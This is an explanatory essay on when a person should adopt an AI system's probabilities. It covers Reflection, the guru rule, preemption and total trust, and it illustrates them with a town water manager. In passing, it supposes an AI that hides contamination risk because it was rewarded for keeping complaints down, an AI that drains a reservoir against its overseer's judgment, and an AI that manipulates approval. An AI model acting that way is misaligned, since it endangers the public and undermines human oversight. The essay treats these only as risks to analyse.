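# Deferring to an AI's world model: when to trust its beliefs, and how to translate them

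## What does it mean to defer to an AI's world model?

Epistemic deference means letting another's beliefs replace one's own. Patients defer to doctors about diagnoses, and nearly everyone defers to the forecast about rain. Philosophers use the word "expert" broadly for whatever one defers to. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the objective chances and to a person's own current evidence, as well as to people who are smarter or better informed. An AI system could also be an expert in this sense. If it predicts the world better than the people it serves, they have a reason to rely on it, but it may make its predictions with concepts they do not have.

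### The water manager

Every morning, a town's water manager checks the turbidity, chlorine and pressure readings and yesterday's laboratory results, then decides whether to tell the town to boil its water. She cares whether the water is safe to drink, but no instrument measures that, so she has to infer it. An AI system trained on years of these readings advises her, and it predicts tomorrow's readings much better than she can. To make its predictions, it computes several hundred intermediate numbers, none of which stands for "safe to drink".

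The manager is the *principal*, the person who decides whether to rely on another's beliefs. Her *credence* in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. This morning, her credence that the water is unsafe is 0.05. Her *world model* is the whole probability distribution from which her credences come, covering what she observes and the hidden variables she uses to explain it. "Safe to drink" is a hidden, or *latent*, variable because she infers it and never observes it. Each of the AI's several hundred numbers is also a latent variable. An *ontology* is the set of variables and distinctions that a world model uses. Hers has a few dozen entries with English names, while the AI's has several hundred unnamed ones.

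She chooses the act with the higher *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Say that issuing a boil-water notice has a value of −1 whether or not the water is safe, and that staying silent has a value of −4 if the water is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. At a credence of 0.05 that the water is unsafe, staying silent has an expected utility of −0.2 and issuing a notice has −1, so she stays silent. She would issue the notice if her credence rose above 0.25.

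Suppose the AI does have a variable for unsafe water and reports a probability of 0.30. The manager *defers* to the AI if she adopts 0.30 as her own credence, and she then works out for herself that a notice is the better choice. She *delegates* to it if she connects it to the notice system and lets it choose. Dorst and colleagues treat the two as nearly the same ("deferring opinions is deferring decisions"). On their account, deferring to an expert means preferring that any decision be made with the expert's opinions instead of your own, as if you had given the expert power of attorney. They add that deference can be local. You might defer to the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The manager could likewise defer to the AI about the pipes but not about what a notice costs the town.

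### How reliance can fail

The AI's beliefs may be inaccurate. For example, if its training data came from dry years, then in a wet spring it might put the chance of sewage entering the mains at 2% on days when the real frequency is nearer 20%. If the manager adopts the AI's estimate, people could fall ill.

The AI may also have different aims from the person relying on it. Suppose its forecasts are excellent, but the engineers rewarded it for keeping complaints down, and notices produce complaints. It then advises against a notice on a morning when contamination is likely according to its own model. Relying on such an AI may still be reasonable. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and doctors who give their case less time than they would like,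 because the adviser's competence makes up for the difference. Someone who cannot tell whether the AI shares their aims can limit its discretion. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer in that position, who restricts how often the AI may choose to treat and how informative its inputs are.

The AI's variables may also not mean what the manager takes them to mean. The engineers look for something she can read and find a latent variable that was high on every day the water passed the laboratory's tests and low on every day it failed. They label the variable "safe". One week, solvent from a dry cleaner's seeps into the supply. The variable tracks whether the sample will pass, and the laboratory doesn't test for solvents, so the variable stays high. The town drinks solvent even though the AI predicts accurately and has no aim that conflicts with the manager's.

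This mislabelling is harder to catch than inaccuracy. Comparing logged forecasts with outcomes will reveal the wet-spring error after enough wet days, but not the wrong label, because the logged outcomes are laboratory results, which the variable always predicted correctly.

### Persuasion, evidence and obedience

Suppose the AI displays a map of pressure readings, and the manager sees for herself that groundwater must be getting in at a broken main. She has not deferred to the AI, because her belief rests on the map. She would keep that belief even if she learned that the AI was defective, whereas she would give up a belief she held by deference. Lange (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that human experts, even when they don't explain their grounds, share a framework with their listeners that lets the listeners reconstruct some of their reasoning. Many AI systems share no such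 framework, so a manager advised by one often has only the number it gives her.

She can still treat the number as evidence, as she would treat a reading from a gauge. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, contrasts this approach, which statisticians call supra-Bayesianism, with deference proper. The manager conditions on the fact that the AI gave this report, by Bayes' rule:

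new credence in "unsafe" = P(report | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(report)

Suppose she thinks the AI would report exactly 0.30 on 20% of days when the water is unsafe and on 4% of days when it is safe. Her credence that the water is unsafe then rises from 0.05 to 0.01/0.048, or about 0.21. That is below her threshold of 0.25, so she doesn't issue the notice. If she had deferred to the AI, her credence would be 0.30 and she would issue it.

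Roussos objects that the figure the expert reports does not enter this calculation directly. The answer depends on the manager's uninformed starting credence and on how likely she thought this exact report was, which she knows little about. The Bayesian can reply that this dependence is a merit, because it lets her response reflect what she thinks of this particular source. Roussos accepts that this matters when the expert's quality is in doubt, but thinks it matters little otherwise.

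Some philosophers, called preemptionists, hold that a recognised authority's verdict should entirely replace our own reasons. Their main argument is that if a source has a reliably better track record than ours, mixing in our own judgement pulls the result back towards our worse record. But a better track record shows only that replacing our credence with the expert's beats ignoring the expert, not that it beats combining the two. *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is clearly better than we are, yet when she says 75%, our best estimate is 70%. We would rather act on her probabilities than on our earlier ones, but we do better still by combining them. Reflection, the rule that we should adopt exactly the credence the expert reports, forbids this. Combining well does, however, take some knowledge of how the expert's reports relate to the truth, which Roussos's layperson lacks.

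Lange also rejects preemption for AI and instead counts its output as one reason among others. One worry is that people will wrongly assume that a successful system's output already reflects whatever they know. For example, the manager may have watched a contractor open a valve that no sensor monitors. On Lange's rule, the user withholds or revisits deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the output plausibly does not reflect. Otherwise the user defers, so the manager adopts the system's 0.30 when none of these exceptions applies. The rule is therefore closer to deference than "one reason among others" suggests.

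Obedience is easier to distinguish from deference. If a town ordinance requires the manager to issue a notice whenever the AI calls for one, she can comply while her credence stays at 0.05.

### One space of possibilities, or two

So far we have pretended that the AI has a variable for unsafe water, and the standard theory of deference needs a similar assumption. Dorst and colleagues begin with a set W of possible worlds and treat a claim as the subset of W where it is true. The expert and the person deferring each have a probability function over these subsets. The expert's function may differ from world to world, since the person deferring may not know what the expert thinks. "Adopt the expert's credence in q" makes sense because q is the same set of worlds for both. Herrmann and colleagues likewise put the beliefs of principal and agent on one set of states. Their framework covers inaccurate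 beliefs, divergent aims, and differences in *reach* (the range of acts open to an agent), but it cannot represent a variable with the wrong label.

Roussos comes closest to this problem when discussing awareness. Experts regularly talk about things that laypeople have never considered, such as a hurricane in London, and in the extreme case about things for which laypeople have no concept. A person with no attitude to a proposition cannot already have a rule for revising her credence in it. Roussos therefore lets her space of possibilities grow when she hears the expert's report. This can happen by refinement, as when someone who distinguished only rain and shine starts to distinguish warm rain from cold rain, or by expansion, as when she adds "hurricane" to the list. She keeps her old credences as far as possible and gives the new possibility the probability that the expert reported.

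Try this on the AI as it really is. It reports a probability of 0.3 that its latent variable number 212 will be high tonight. The manager adds "212 is high" to her list of possibilities, and defers: her credence in it is 0.3. Should she issue a notice? Her credence that the water is unsafe ought now to be

P(unsafe | 212 high) × 0.3 + P(unsafe | 212 low) × 0.7

and she has neither of the conditional probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.02, the result is about 0.28 and she should issue the notice. If they are 0.02 and 0.1, it is about 0.08 and she should not. Roussos recognises the gap: someone who had never heard of a proposition has no earlier conditional credences about it, so the usual rules for spreading the change to her other beliefs do not apply. In simple cases the remaining constraints may still settle the answer. With several hundred unnamed variables they will not.

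One can always create a shared space by forming every combination of the manager's variables with the AI's, but that space doesn't come with the probabilities she needed to link the two sets. Those probabilities amount to a *translation*, a map from the variables of one world model to those of another. *Constituting What Counts*, a philosophical paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion from phenomenology. It argues that people and AI systems each build up their own picture of what exists, that these pictures don't automatically line up, and that the remedy is an interface in which humans specify the lasting objects and machines infer the processes those objects undergo. This argument for having an interface doesn't establish whether one can be built for a given network.

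### Human utility, AI beliefs

Much of the interest in deferring to an AI comes from a design that divides the labour in an appealing way. People know what they want, and the machine knows what will happen. So let it evaluate outcomes by the human's utility function and predict them with its own beliefs. Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, states the rule in order to argue against it. On evidence e, the robot takes the act a that maximises

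Σ_s P_R(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)

Here s ranges over complete states of the world, P_R is the robot's probability function, U_H is the human's utility function, and "R(e) = a" is the proposition that the robot takes action a given evidence e. Demski's alternative, policy alignment, replaces P_R with the human's probability function, P_H. The robot then does what the human would expect to turn out best.

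Demski gives several arguments for having an AI use the human's beliefs, P_H, even when its own, P_R, predict better. The most important one here concerns conflicting priors. Suppose the AI is nearly certain, based on its model, that draining the reservoir tonight will greatly benefit the town. The manager thinks it would be a disaster, and there is no time to test either view. The AI will drain the reservoir if it uses P_R but not if it uses P_H. Demski concedes that perhaps such a situation should never arise, and that an AI with the right values might itself want safeguards against it.

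Another argument is that behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from values. If the manager never prepares for a dam failure, she may think it very unlikely, or she may care little about the consequences, and all her choices fit both explanations. Policy alignment needs only the combination of beliefs and values, so it does not have to separate them. Demski also uses a puzzle in which a predictor asks for money if a coin lands one way. If it had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid anyone it expected to hand over the money when asked. The "coin" is a digit of pi that the AI knows and the human does not, so the AI refuses to pay when the human would want it to. Demski admits that this will not persuade readers who would refuse to pay anyway.

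One commenter on *Policy Alignment* objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even though the human, unaware of what it knows, would disapprove. Demski replied that this depends on what the human thinks of the AI. A human who believes the AI is well calibrated about lottery tickets will approve of a policy of buying them, and the AI will then buy, but one who believes it is deluded has no reason to want the purchase. Another commenter protested that the point of such a helper is that it is smarter than its owner and can reach outcomes the owner could not foresee. Demski replied that if you trust some algorithm's beliefs more than your own, the AI may use those beliefs on your behalf, since you would prefer it to.

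These replies bring the two designs much closer together. Policy alignment uses the AI's beliefs wherever the human's own beliefs endorse them, and a theory of deference would explain when they should. The remaining dispute is about cases where the AI is right but the human has no grounds for thinking so. The lottery commenter would be content with an AI that had the true probabilities and the true utility function, even if it could justify neither. Demski would not call that AI aligned, because people would have no reason to trust it and might reasonably want to shut it down.

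One weakness of policy alignment is that if the AI may keep explaining a plan until the human approves, it is aligning itself to something it can manipulate. Wei Dai thought the choice between the AI's beliefs and the human's depended on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective about possible worlds, he argued, the AI should use its greater intelligence to work them out. If they express how much a person cares about each world, perhaps it should learn the person's probabilities. Another commenter, if forced to choose on engineering grounds, would have the AI use its own beliefs and ask for clarification whenever the result strayed too far from what the human would approve. Demski himself did not entirely accept policy alignment, because he did not entirely accept the decision theory behind it.

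Both sides of the exchange mostly treated the AI's beliefs as better or worse beliefs about the same things. The formula also requires P_R and U_H to be functions of the same list of states, because each term of the sum multiplies the probability of a state s by the utility of that same s. In the water case, however, the AI assigns probabilities to settings of its several hundred numbers, while the manager assigns utilities to safe and unsafe water. Alignment researchers discuss this mismatch as the pointers problem. Without a translation between the two lists, she cannot compute the sum even if she trusts all the AI's probabilities.

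## When should one adopt another's probabilities?

Even if "unsafe" picks out the same possibilities for the manager and the AI, so that nothing needs translating, the manager still has to decide how the AI's probability should affect her own. The best-known formal answer, Reflection, is that she should adopt the AI's probability. That goes wrong when she knows something the AI doesn't, or when the AI is unsure of its own expertise.

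### Reflection

Write π for the manager's credences and P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be. She doesn't know which probability function P is, so she has several candidates in mind. If ρ is one of them, Reflection requires that for every claim q

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

Someone who defers to an expert should have credences ρ on the supposition that the expert's credences are ρ. If ρ assigns probability 0.30 to the water being unsafe, her credence that it is unsafe should be 0.30 on that supposition.

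Bas van Fraassen proposed the rule in 1984 for one expert, a person's own future self. If you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 25%, then on that supposition you should give it 25% today. Haim Gaifman (1988) used "expert" for anyone whose probabilities a person adopts in this way. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) adapts Gaifman's term to a local weather forecaster, who is an expert about the weather but perhaps about nothing else.

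Even before a report arrives, Reflection requires the manager's credence to equal the average of the credences she thinks the expert might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects the AI to report 0.02 on nine mornings in ten and 0.32 on the tenth, the average is 0.05, which matches her own credence. If she expected an average of 0.10 and stayed at 0.05, she would already be violating Reflection.

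The case for adopting another's probabilities is clearest when a weather forecaster is calibrated, meaning that it rains on 60% of the days to which she gives a 60% chance of rain, and likewise for her other figures. Suppose you know she is calibrated and she gives tomorrow a 60% chance of rain. If you have no other information about tomorrow, you can't distinguish it from the other days she gave 60%, so your credence in rain should be 0.6. Calibration alone doesn't show that she knows much, since someone who gave the yearly average every day would be calibrated too. You should still adopt that person's figure if you know nothing more, but not if you have further evidence, such as having seen the clouds.

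Elga distinguishes the forecaster's information from her judgment, meaning how she forms opinions from that information. You accept both when you adopt her probability. Either can fail, even when the expert is your future self. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive. He is right not to adopt that confidence now, because he distrusts his midnight judgment. Joe had sushi for breakfast today and expects to have forgotten it in a year. He shouldn't become unsure now about what he ate, because his future self will lack information that he has. Both men reasonably violate Reflection. The MIT thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* treats such violations as a kind of self-doubt, not as incoherence.

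Reflection also requires deferring to an expert whatever probability they give, and few real sources deserve that. Elga would defer to his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

The rule concerns the manager's conditional credences before she hears the AI's report. Demski calls this "endorsement": you endorse a source if, conditional on its giving a probability p, your own probability is p. He suggests keeping "deference" for actually adopting the source's probability once you learn it. A conditional credence is something like a plan for updating, and there can be good reasons to depart from a plan. Suppose the manager reads the AI's test results in January and endorses its figures on burst mains. In March it gives a probability of 0.02 that the main on Mill Street has burst, but she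 is standing in floodwater there. Her plan was for learning the report alone, and she has now also seen the flood. She may have been right to endorse the AI in January and still be right not to defer to it now.

### Evidence the expert lacks

Elga has a less dramatic case. His forecaster gives rain a probability of 5%, but he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt 5%, and he shouldn't ignore her either. He should have the credence that she would have if she knew about the seeding. With X for the evidence that only the principal has, the rule becomes

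π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | X)

Elga calls an advisor you treat this way a *guru*. Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert, though many real experts are a mix of both. A database expert has more information than you, so you adopt her credences as they stand. An analyst expert is better than you at judging how one claim bears on another, so you adopt her credences conditional on your own evidence.

Return to the unmonitored valve that the manager saw a contractor open. Suppose that the AI's credences for a morning like this one, written as expected counts in 1,000 such mornings, are these:

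| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Valve closed | 30 | 950 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The AI reports 40/1,000, or 0.04. The manager issues a notice only above 0.25, so if she adopts that figure, she doesn't issue one. If she instead treats the AI as a guru, she adopts its credence conditional on the valve being open, which is 10/20, or 0.5, and issues the notice. She still relies on the AI's judgment, and adds only the fact that the valve is open.

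She does need to be sure that the AI doesn't know the valve is open. The valve is 24 times as likely to be open when the water is unsafe (10 mornings in 40) as when it is safe (10 in 960). Suppose the AI has taken the valve into account and reports 0.5. If she then multiplies the odds by 24, she counts the valve twice and reaches 0.96. The guru rule avoids this mistake because it uses the AI's credence conditional on the valve being open. If the AI is already certain that the valve is open, that credence is still 0.5.

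The rule does need the expert's conditional credence, which you can't work out from a single reported number. You can tell a human forecaster about the clouds and ask again. The manager can do the same with an AI that has a variable for the valve. But an AI without one has no credence conditional on the valve being open, so she has to guess what a better-informed version of it would report.

Knowing how you would respond to each of two AI systems alone does not settle how to respond to both, because you also need to know how much of their evidence they share. *How to serve two epistemic masters* gives the example of two investigators who have looked at different evidence about a crime and each give 0.8 to Jones being the culprit. On learning both opinions, you might reasonably go above 0.8. If you started at 0.5, and the two bodies of evidence are independent given whether Jones did it, each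 investigator's evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they bring you to 16 to 1, or about 0.94. If both investigators had read the same file, 0.8 might be right.

You can't always rank sources by asking which one you would still follow after hearing from the other. Suppose the water is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Sensor A is wrong a quarter of the time, sensor B is wrong one time in a hundred, and a fault light comes on exactly when B is wrong. You would follow B over A. You would also follow A whatever the fault light showed, since the light alone gives no information about the water. But you would not follow B when the light was on, because B would then be wrong.

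### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Philosophers of testimony have a parallel dispute about reasons. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, defends preemptionism, the view that an authority's belief replaces the novice's own reasons. Jennifer Lackey holds that expert testimony is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. The preemptionists' main argument, as we saw, is that combining an authority's judgment with a novice's less reliable one gives a less accurate result than using the authority's alone.

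Raz's argument is correct about the manager in a simple case. Suppose the AI gives only a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and is right 90% of the time, while the manager's own verdicts are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that safe and unsafe water are equally likely and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of mornings, and the AI will be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. If the manager overrules it in a random half of these disagreements, she will be right 85% of the time overall, compared with 90% if she always follows it.

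But someone who weighs both verdicts need not overrule anyone at random. When the AI's verdict is "safe" and the manager's is "unsafe", the probability that the water is unsafe is 8/26, or about 0.31. That is above her threshold, so she should issue a notice even though the AI is probably right. A preemptionist manager would set her own verdict aside, put the probability at 0.10, and issue no notice. Preemption picks the verdict that is more likely to be true but gets the probability wrong, and she needs the right probability because one mistake is four times as bad as the other.

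Arnon Keren suggests a compromise in which the novice sometimes suspends judgment when she and the authority disagree. This avoids some errors, but if suspending judgment means a credence of 0.5, it discards the information that the AI is right in 18 of 26 disagreements.

All this assumed that the manager's errors are independent of the AI's. If her verdict instead comes entirely from gauges that the AI also reads, and the AI has already extracted all the information in them, then her verdict adds nothing and 0.10 is the right probability after all. I think much of the dispute is over the factual question of how much of her evidence the AI has already used.

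Lange makes an exception for users of AI who have reasons that the output plausibly does not reflect, and whether it applies depends on the same question. The manager who saw the valve has such a reason, unlike the manager who has only reread the gauges.

Critics of preemption also ask what happens when an authority gives absurd advice. Suppose a doctor you have always trusted prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. If her verdict replaces your own reasons, you seem obliged to take them. Zagzebski replies that you may stop regarding the doctor as an authority, and so need not obey her, because your belief that nobody should take so many pills is more likely to be true than your judgment that she is a good guide to your health. Lackey objects that once you have set aside your own reasons about the pills, you have no way to recognise the advice as absurd. A preemptionist can answer that you set those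 reasons aside only when judging the dose, and may still use them when judging the doctor. This answer lets you refuse the pills, but it concedes a good deal to Lackey, since your own reasons about the dose now help to decide whether you accept her advice.

Ordinary uncertainty about the source leads the same way. Suppose that, after hearing the AI's 0.30, the manager gives a probability w to its being the better judge of this question. If it is, she wants its 0.30, and if it isn't, she wants her own 0.05. A simple compromise is to average the two:

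new credence = 0.30w + 0.05(1 − w)

This exceeds 0.25 only if w is above 0.8. Her own opinion has no effect only if w is 1, and she will rarely be that sure of any source. The average is a rough tool because it can never exceed both figures, as the credence about Jones did. It suits cases where the two parties have the same evidence and she is unsure only which of them interprets it better. How she could choose a sensible w is a question for later.

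### Experts who doubt their own expertise

An expert can also doubt itself. Dorst and colleagues call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. If the expert is modest, Reflection fails even when the principal has no evidence of her own.

Suppose the town has two hydrologists, Bob and Carol, who know each other's opinions and disagree. "The expert" is whichever of them is the better judge of the water. Alice, who is deciding whom to follow, thinks it could be either. Bob gives probability 0.8 to himself being the expert and 0.2 to Carol. Let P be the expert's credences and ρ be Bob's, so that "Bob is the expert" is the claim P = ρ. The contradiction follows in three steps.

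1. Reflection applies to every claim, including the claim that Bob is the expert. So Alice must have π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = ρ(P = ρ).
2. The right-hand side is Bob's credence that he is the expert, which is 0.8.
3. The left-hand side is the probability of a claim given that same claim, which is 1 by the laws of probability.

Alice cannot satisfy both demands unless Bob is certain that he is the expert. The conflict also doesn't arise if Alice is certain that Bob isn't the expert, because the conditional probability is then undefined. The same goes for Carol and any other candidate. Reflection therefore permits deference only to experts whom one is sure are immodest.

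Applying Reflection only to claims about the water, and not to claims about who the expert is, doesn't avoid the problem, because doubts about expertise affect opinions about the water. Suppose Carol has warned of contamination. Bob thinks the probability that the water is unsafe is 0.15 if he is the expert and 0.75 if Carol is. He is 80% confident that he is the expert, so his overall credence is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.27. Now suppose Alice learns that Bob is the expert. If she adopts his 0.27, she is above the threshold for a notice. But more than half of that 0.27 comes from the possibility that Carol is the expert, which Alice has just ruled out, so she should use 0.15 instead.

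Dorst gives another example in *Evidence*, where the "expert" is whichever member of a panel has the opinions that the evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you are split evenly between Imani and yourself. Suppose you learn that the expert, whoever it is, has credence 0.5 that Imani is the expert. According to Reflection, you should adopt 0.5. But Imani's credence in that claim is 1, so the expert must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should fall to 0. Dorst explains that the expert's credence could only have been 0.5 or 1, and a good expert's credences tend to be higher when the claim is true, so the lower value is evidence against the claim.

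Insisting that real experts are never modest would save Reflection, but Dorst argues that it would also make it irrational to learn from disagreement. Suppose you and a colleague look at two spoons and have the same evidence about which is longer. You are confident that it is the top one, but you discover that she isn't. Most people think you should become less confident. But if you were certain that the evidence supported your confidence, you would dismiss her opinion as a mistake and stay just as confident. Her opinion can change yours only if you already thought you might have misread the evidence. Similarly, an AI trained on data from dry years ought to give some probability to its figures being the wrong ones to use in a wet spring. A rule that allowed deference only to systems without such doubts would favour the overconfident ones.

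### New Reflection and the anti-expert

The repair follows from what went wrong with Bob's 0.27. When Alice supposes that Bob is the expert, she supposes something that Bob himself doesn't know. She should therefore treat it as she would treat any other evidence that he lacks, and ask what his credences would be if he had it. This gives *New Reflection*:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

Hall and David Lewis proposed a principle of this form for objective chance in 1994, and Elga later did so for rational credence. The principle is the guru rule with "ρ is the expert" as the extra evidence. The contradiction disappears because both sides now equal 1 when q is the claim that Bob is the expert. The rule also gives Alice the correct probability, 0.15, that the water is unsafe. If an expert is certain of its own expertise, the extra condition changes nothing, so New Reflection is the same as Reflection.

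Dorst and colleagues accept that deference requires New Reflection but deny that New Reflection is enough. Their counterexample has only two possible worlds, and in each the expert gives a probability of 0.2 to the actual world and 0.8 to the other. Any figure below one half would work in place of 0.2. Suppose the water is safe in one world and unsafe in the other, and the manager thinks the two equally likely. The expert gives a probability of 0.8 to the water being unsafe if it is safe, and only 0.2 if it is unsafe. The manager knows that the expert favours the wrong answer in both worlds.

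She nevertheless satisfies New Reflection. Suppose the expert's credence in unsafe water is 0.8. That happens only in the world where the water is safe, so the manager is certain that the water is safe. If the expert learned that this credence was its own, it would also learn which world it was in and become certain that the water is safe. The same reasoning applies to the other world, so the two sides of the equation match in both, and the principle does not rule out this expert.

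The manager would do worse by letting the expert control the notices than by deciding for herself. The expert would issue a needless notice when the water was safe, at a value of −1, and stay silent when it was unsafe, at −4, so her expected value from delegating is −2.5. If she decides for herself at a credence of 0.5, she issues a notice either way and gets −1. She is also closer to the truth than the expert in both worlds, since she gives the actual world 0.5 and the expert gives it 0.2. She can still learn from the expert's reports by believing the opposite, but that would not be deference.

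A defender of New Reflection might answer that no genuine expert could have credences like these. Dorst and colleagues allow that this may be true of objective chances, if the right theory of chance rules such credences out. But some sources one might consult could have them, and a theory of deference ought to explain why those sources don't qualify as experts.

New Reflection misses the fault because it constrains only what the manager thinks of the credences the expert would have if told that it is the expert. In the two-world case those corrected credences are perfect, but nobody has told the expert, so it reports, and would act on, its uncorrected ones. Dorst and colleagues replace New Reflection with total trust, which applies to the expert's uncorrected estimates.

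## When is it better to let another's beliefs decide?

Dorst and colleagues arrive at total trust from the idea that deferring to someone's opinions means deferring to them on decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would be at least as happy deciding with the expert's beliefs as with your own, while keeping your own utilities.

### Valuing an expert

A *probability frame* makes this precise. It consists of a finite set W of possible worlds and, for each world w, the probability function P_w that the expert has in that world. A claim is a set of worlds, so "the AI's credence that the water is unsafe is 0.9" is also a claim, and the manager can have a credence in it. Her own credences are a single known function, π, over the same worlds.

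Suppose that after a storm the manager thinks the water is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Herrmann and colleagues give an example of an expert that fits this case:

| World | Manager's credence in this world | AI's credence in "safe" | AI's credence in "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The AI favours the right answer in both worlds. It is also modest, because in the safe world it gives probability 0.2 to the unsafe world, where the AI's credences are different. The AI could be modest in this way if it had imperfect access to its own credences, or if "the AI" meant whichever of two models is the better judge today.

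A *decision problem* is a finite set of options, and an option is a function O that gives a payoff, in the manager's utilities, for each world. If the manager chooses for herself, she takes the option with the highest expected payoff according to π. If she delegates, the AI chooses in each world w an option S_w with the highest expected payoff according to P_w, and she receives S_w(w). Her expected payoff from delegating is

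E_π(S) = Σ_w π(w) S_w(w)

She *values* the AI if E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O) for every decision problem and every option O in it.

At a credence of 0.5 that the water is unsafe, the manager would issue the boil-water notice, for a certain payoff of −1. The AI uses her utilities, so it also issues a notice when its credence in "unsafe" is above 0.25. In the safe world its credence is 0.2, so it issues no notice and she gets 0. In the unsafe world its credence is 0.9, so it issues the notice and she gets −1. Her expected payoff from delegating is therefore −0.5, half the expected loss from deciding for herself. With an even-money bet of 1 on whether the water is safe, she expects 0 if she chooses and 1 if the AI does, because it picks the winning side in both worlds.

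Two favourable decisions don't show that she values the AI, though, because there are infinitely many decision problems. She needs a way to cover them all by looking only at credences.

### Total trust

Let X be any quantity that has a value in each world, such as the number of people who will fall ill or the payoff of an option. Write E(X) for the AI's estimate of X, whatever that turns out to be. The manager *totally trusts* the AI if, for every X and every threshold t that the AI's estimate might reach,

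E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

If she learns that the AI's estimate of a quantity X is at least t, her own estimate of X is at least t. Applying this rule to −X shows that if she learns the AI's estimate of X is at most t, hers is also at most t. A claim counts as a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate of that quantity is the credence in the claim.

In the two-world case, we can check every quantity in a few lines. Suppose X equals x if the water is safe and y if it is unsafe, with y at least as large as x. The AI's estimate of X is 0.8x + 0.2y in the safe world and 0.1x + 0.9y in the unsafe world, so its estimate in the unsafe world is at least as large.

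- If both estimates reach t, the manager learns nothing about which world she is in. Her estimate is 0.5x + 0.5y, which is at least 0.8x + 0.2y and so at least t.
- If only the estimate in the unsafe world reaches t, she learns that the water is unsafe. Her estimate becomes y, which is at least 0.1x + 0.9y and so at least t.

The same argument works with the worlds swapped when x is larger, so she totally trusts this AI.

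The manager doesn't satisfy Reflection. On the supposition that the AI's credences are those in the "safe" row, she is certain that the water is safe, but that row gives "safe" only 0.8. Her credence of 0.5 in "unsafe" also differs from the average of the credences she thinks the AI might have, which is 0.55. Some philosophers have proposed matching that average as a weaker substitute for Reflection. It is a poor substitute because it excludes this AI, which is closer to the truth than she is in both worlds, and admits the anti-expert, whose possible credences of 0.8 and 0.2 average 0.5. Total trust excludes the anti-expert, since the manager becomes certain that the water is safe when she learns that its credence in "unsafe" is at least 0.8.

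Deferring to a modest expert can work when you learn that its estimate is at least t, even though it fails when you learn the exact estimate. Learning the expert's exact credences gives you information that the expert lacks, and this information could move a given credence up or down. If you learn only that the estimate is at least t, the expert would plausibly raise it, if anything, on learning the same thing, so it would still be at least t. You can't combine the two halves of total trust to recover Reflection, because two facts that each support a claim can count against it when taken together.

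The rule also has to cover estimates, and not only probabilities. Dorst had earlier proposed a narrower principle, Trust, which applies the "at least" rule to the expert's credence in each claim, including credences conditional on other claims. He conjectured that this was enough for valuing. A computer search by two of his later co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample:

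| World | Manager's credence | AI's credences in worlds 1, 2, 3 | Payoff of a bet | AI's estimate of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

The manager trusts this AI about every claim in Dorst's sense. But the AI takes the bet in all three worlds, and she would rather refuse it because she estimates its value at −0.26. The payoff depends on all three worlds at once, and no rule about one claim at a time constrains her estimate of it tightly enough. Total trust would require her estimate to be at least 0.3, because the AI's estimate is at least 0.3 in every world. Hers is below zero, so she doesn't totally trust the AI.

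### Why trust, accuracy and delegation go together

The main theorem of *Deference Done Better* is that valuing an expert is equivalent to totally trusting it. Both are also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you are under every strictly proper scoring rule.

A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on an estimate and the true value. It is strictly proper if you expect the lowest penalty only when you report your real estimate. Absolute distance is not strictly proper, because if your credence is 0.7, you expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Squared distance, called the *Brier score*, is strictly proper. The manager's credence that the water is unsafe is 0.5, so her Brier penalty is 0.25 whether the water is safe or not. The AI's penalty is 0.04 if the water is safe and 0.01 if it is unsafe, so she expects the AI's penalty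 to be 0.025, a tenth of hers.

*Valuing the AI implies expecting it to be at least as accurate.* Choosing which credences to hold is a decision problem if the payoff is accuracy. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the AI would choose its own credences in every world, so a manager who delegates the choice ends up with the AI's credences. If she values the AI, she must expect those credences to score at least as well as her own.

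*Expecting greater accuracy implies total trust.* *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) proves this with scores devised by Jason Konek. A gamble assigns a gain or loss to each world. Credences make a mistake about a gamble if acting on them would mean accepting it when it loses or rejecting it when it wins. A Konek score adds up the amounts lost or forgone through these mistakes, giving some gambles more weight than others. If total trust fails, there is, for example, a gamble that the manager would refuse and expects to lose on the occasions when the AI accepts it. The same failure occurs for all gambles with slightly different payoffs. If a score puts enough of its weight on these gambles and their mirror images, the manager expects the AI to be less accurate than she is. So total trust holds if no choice of weights has this result.

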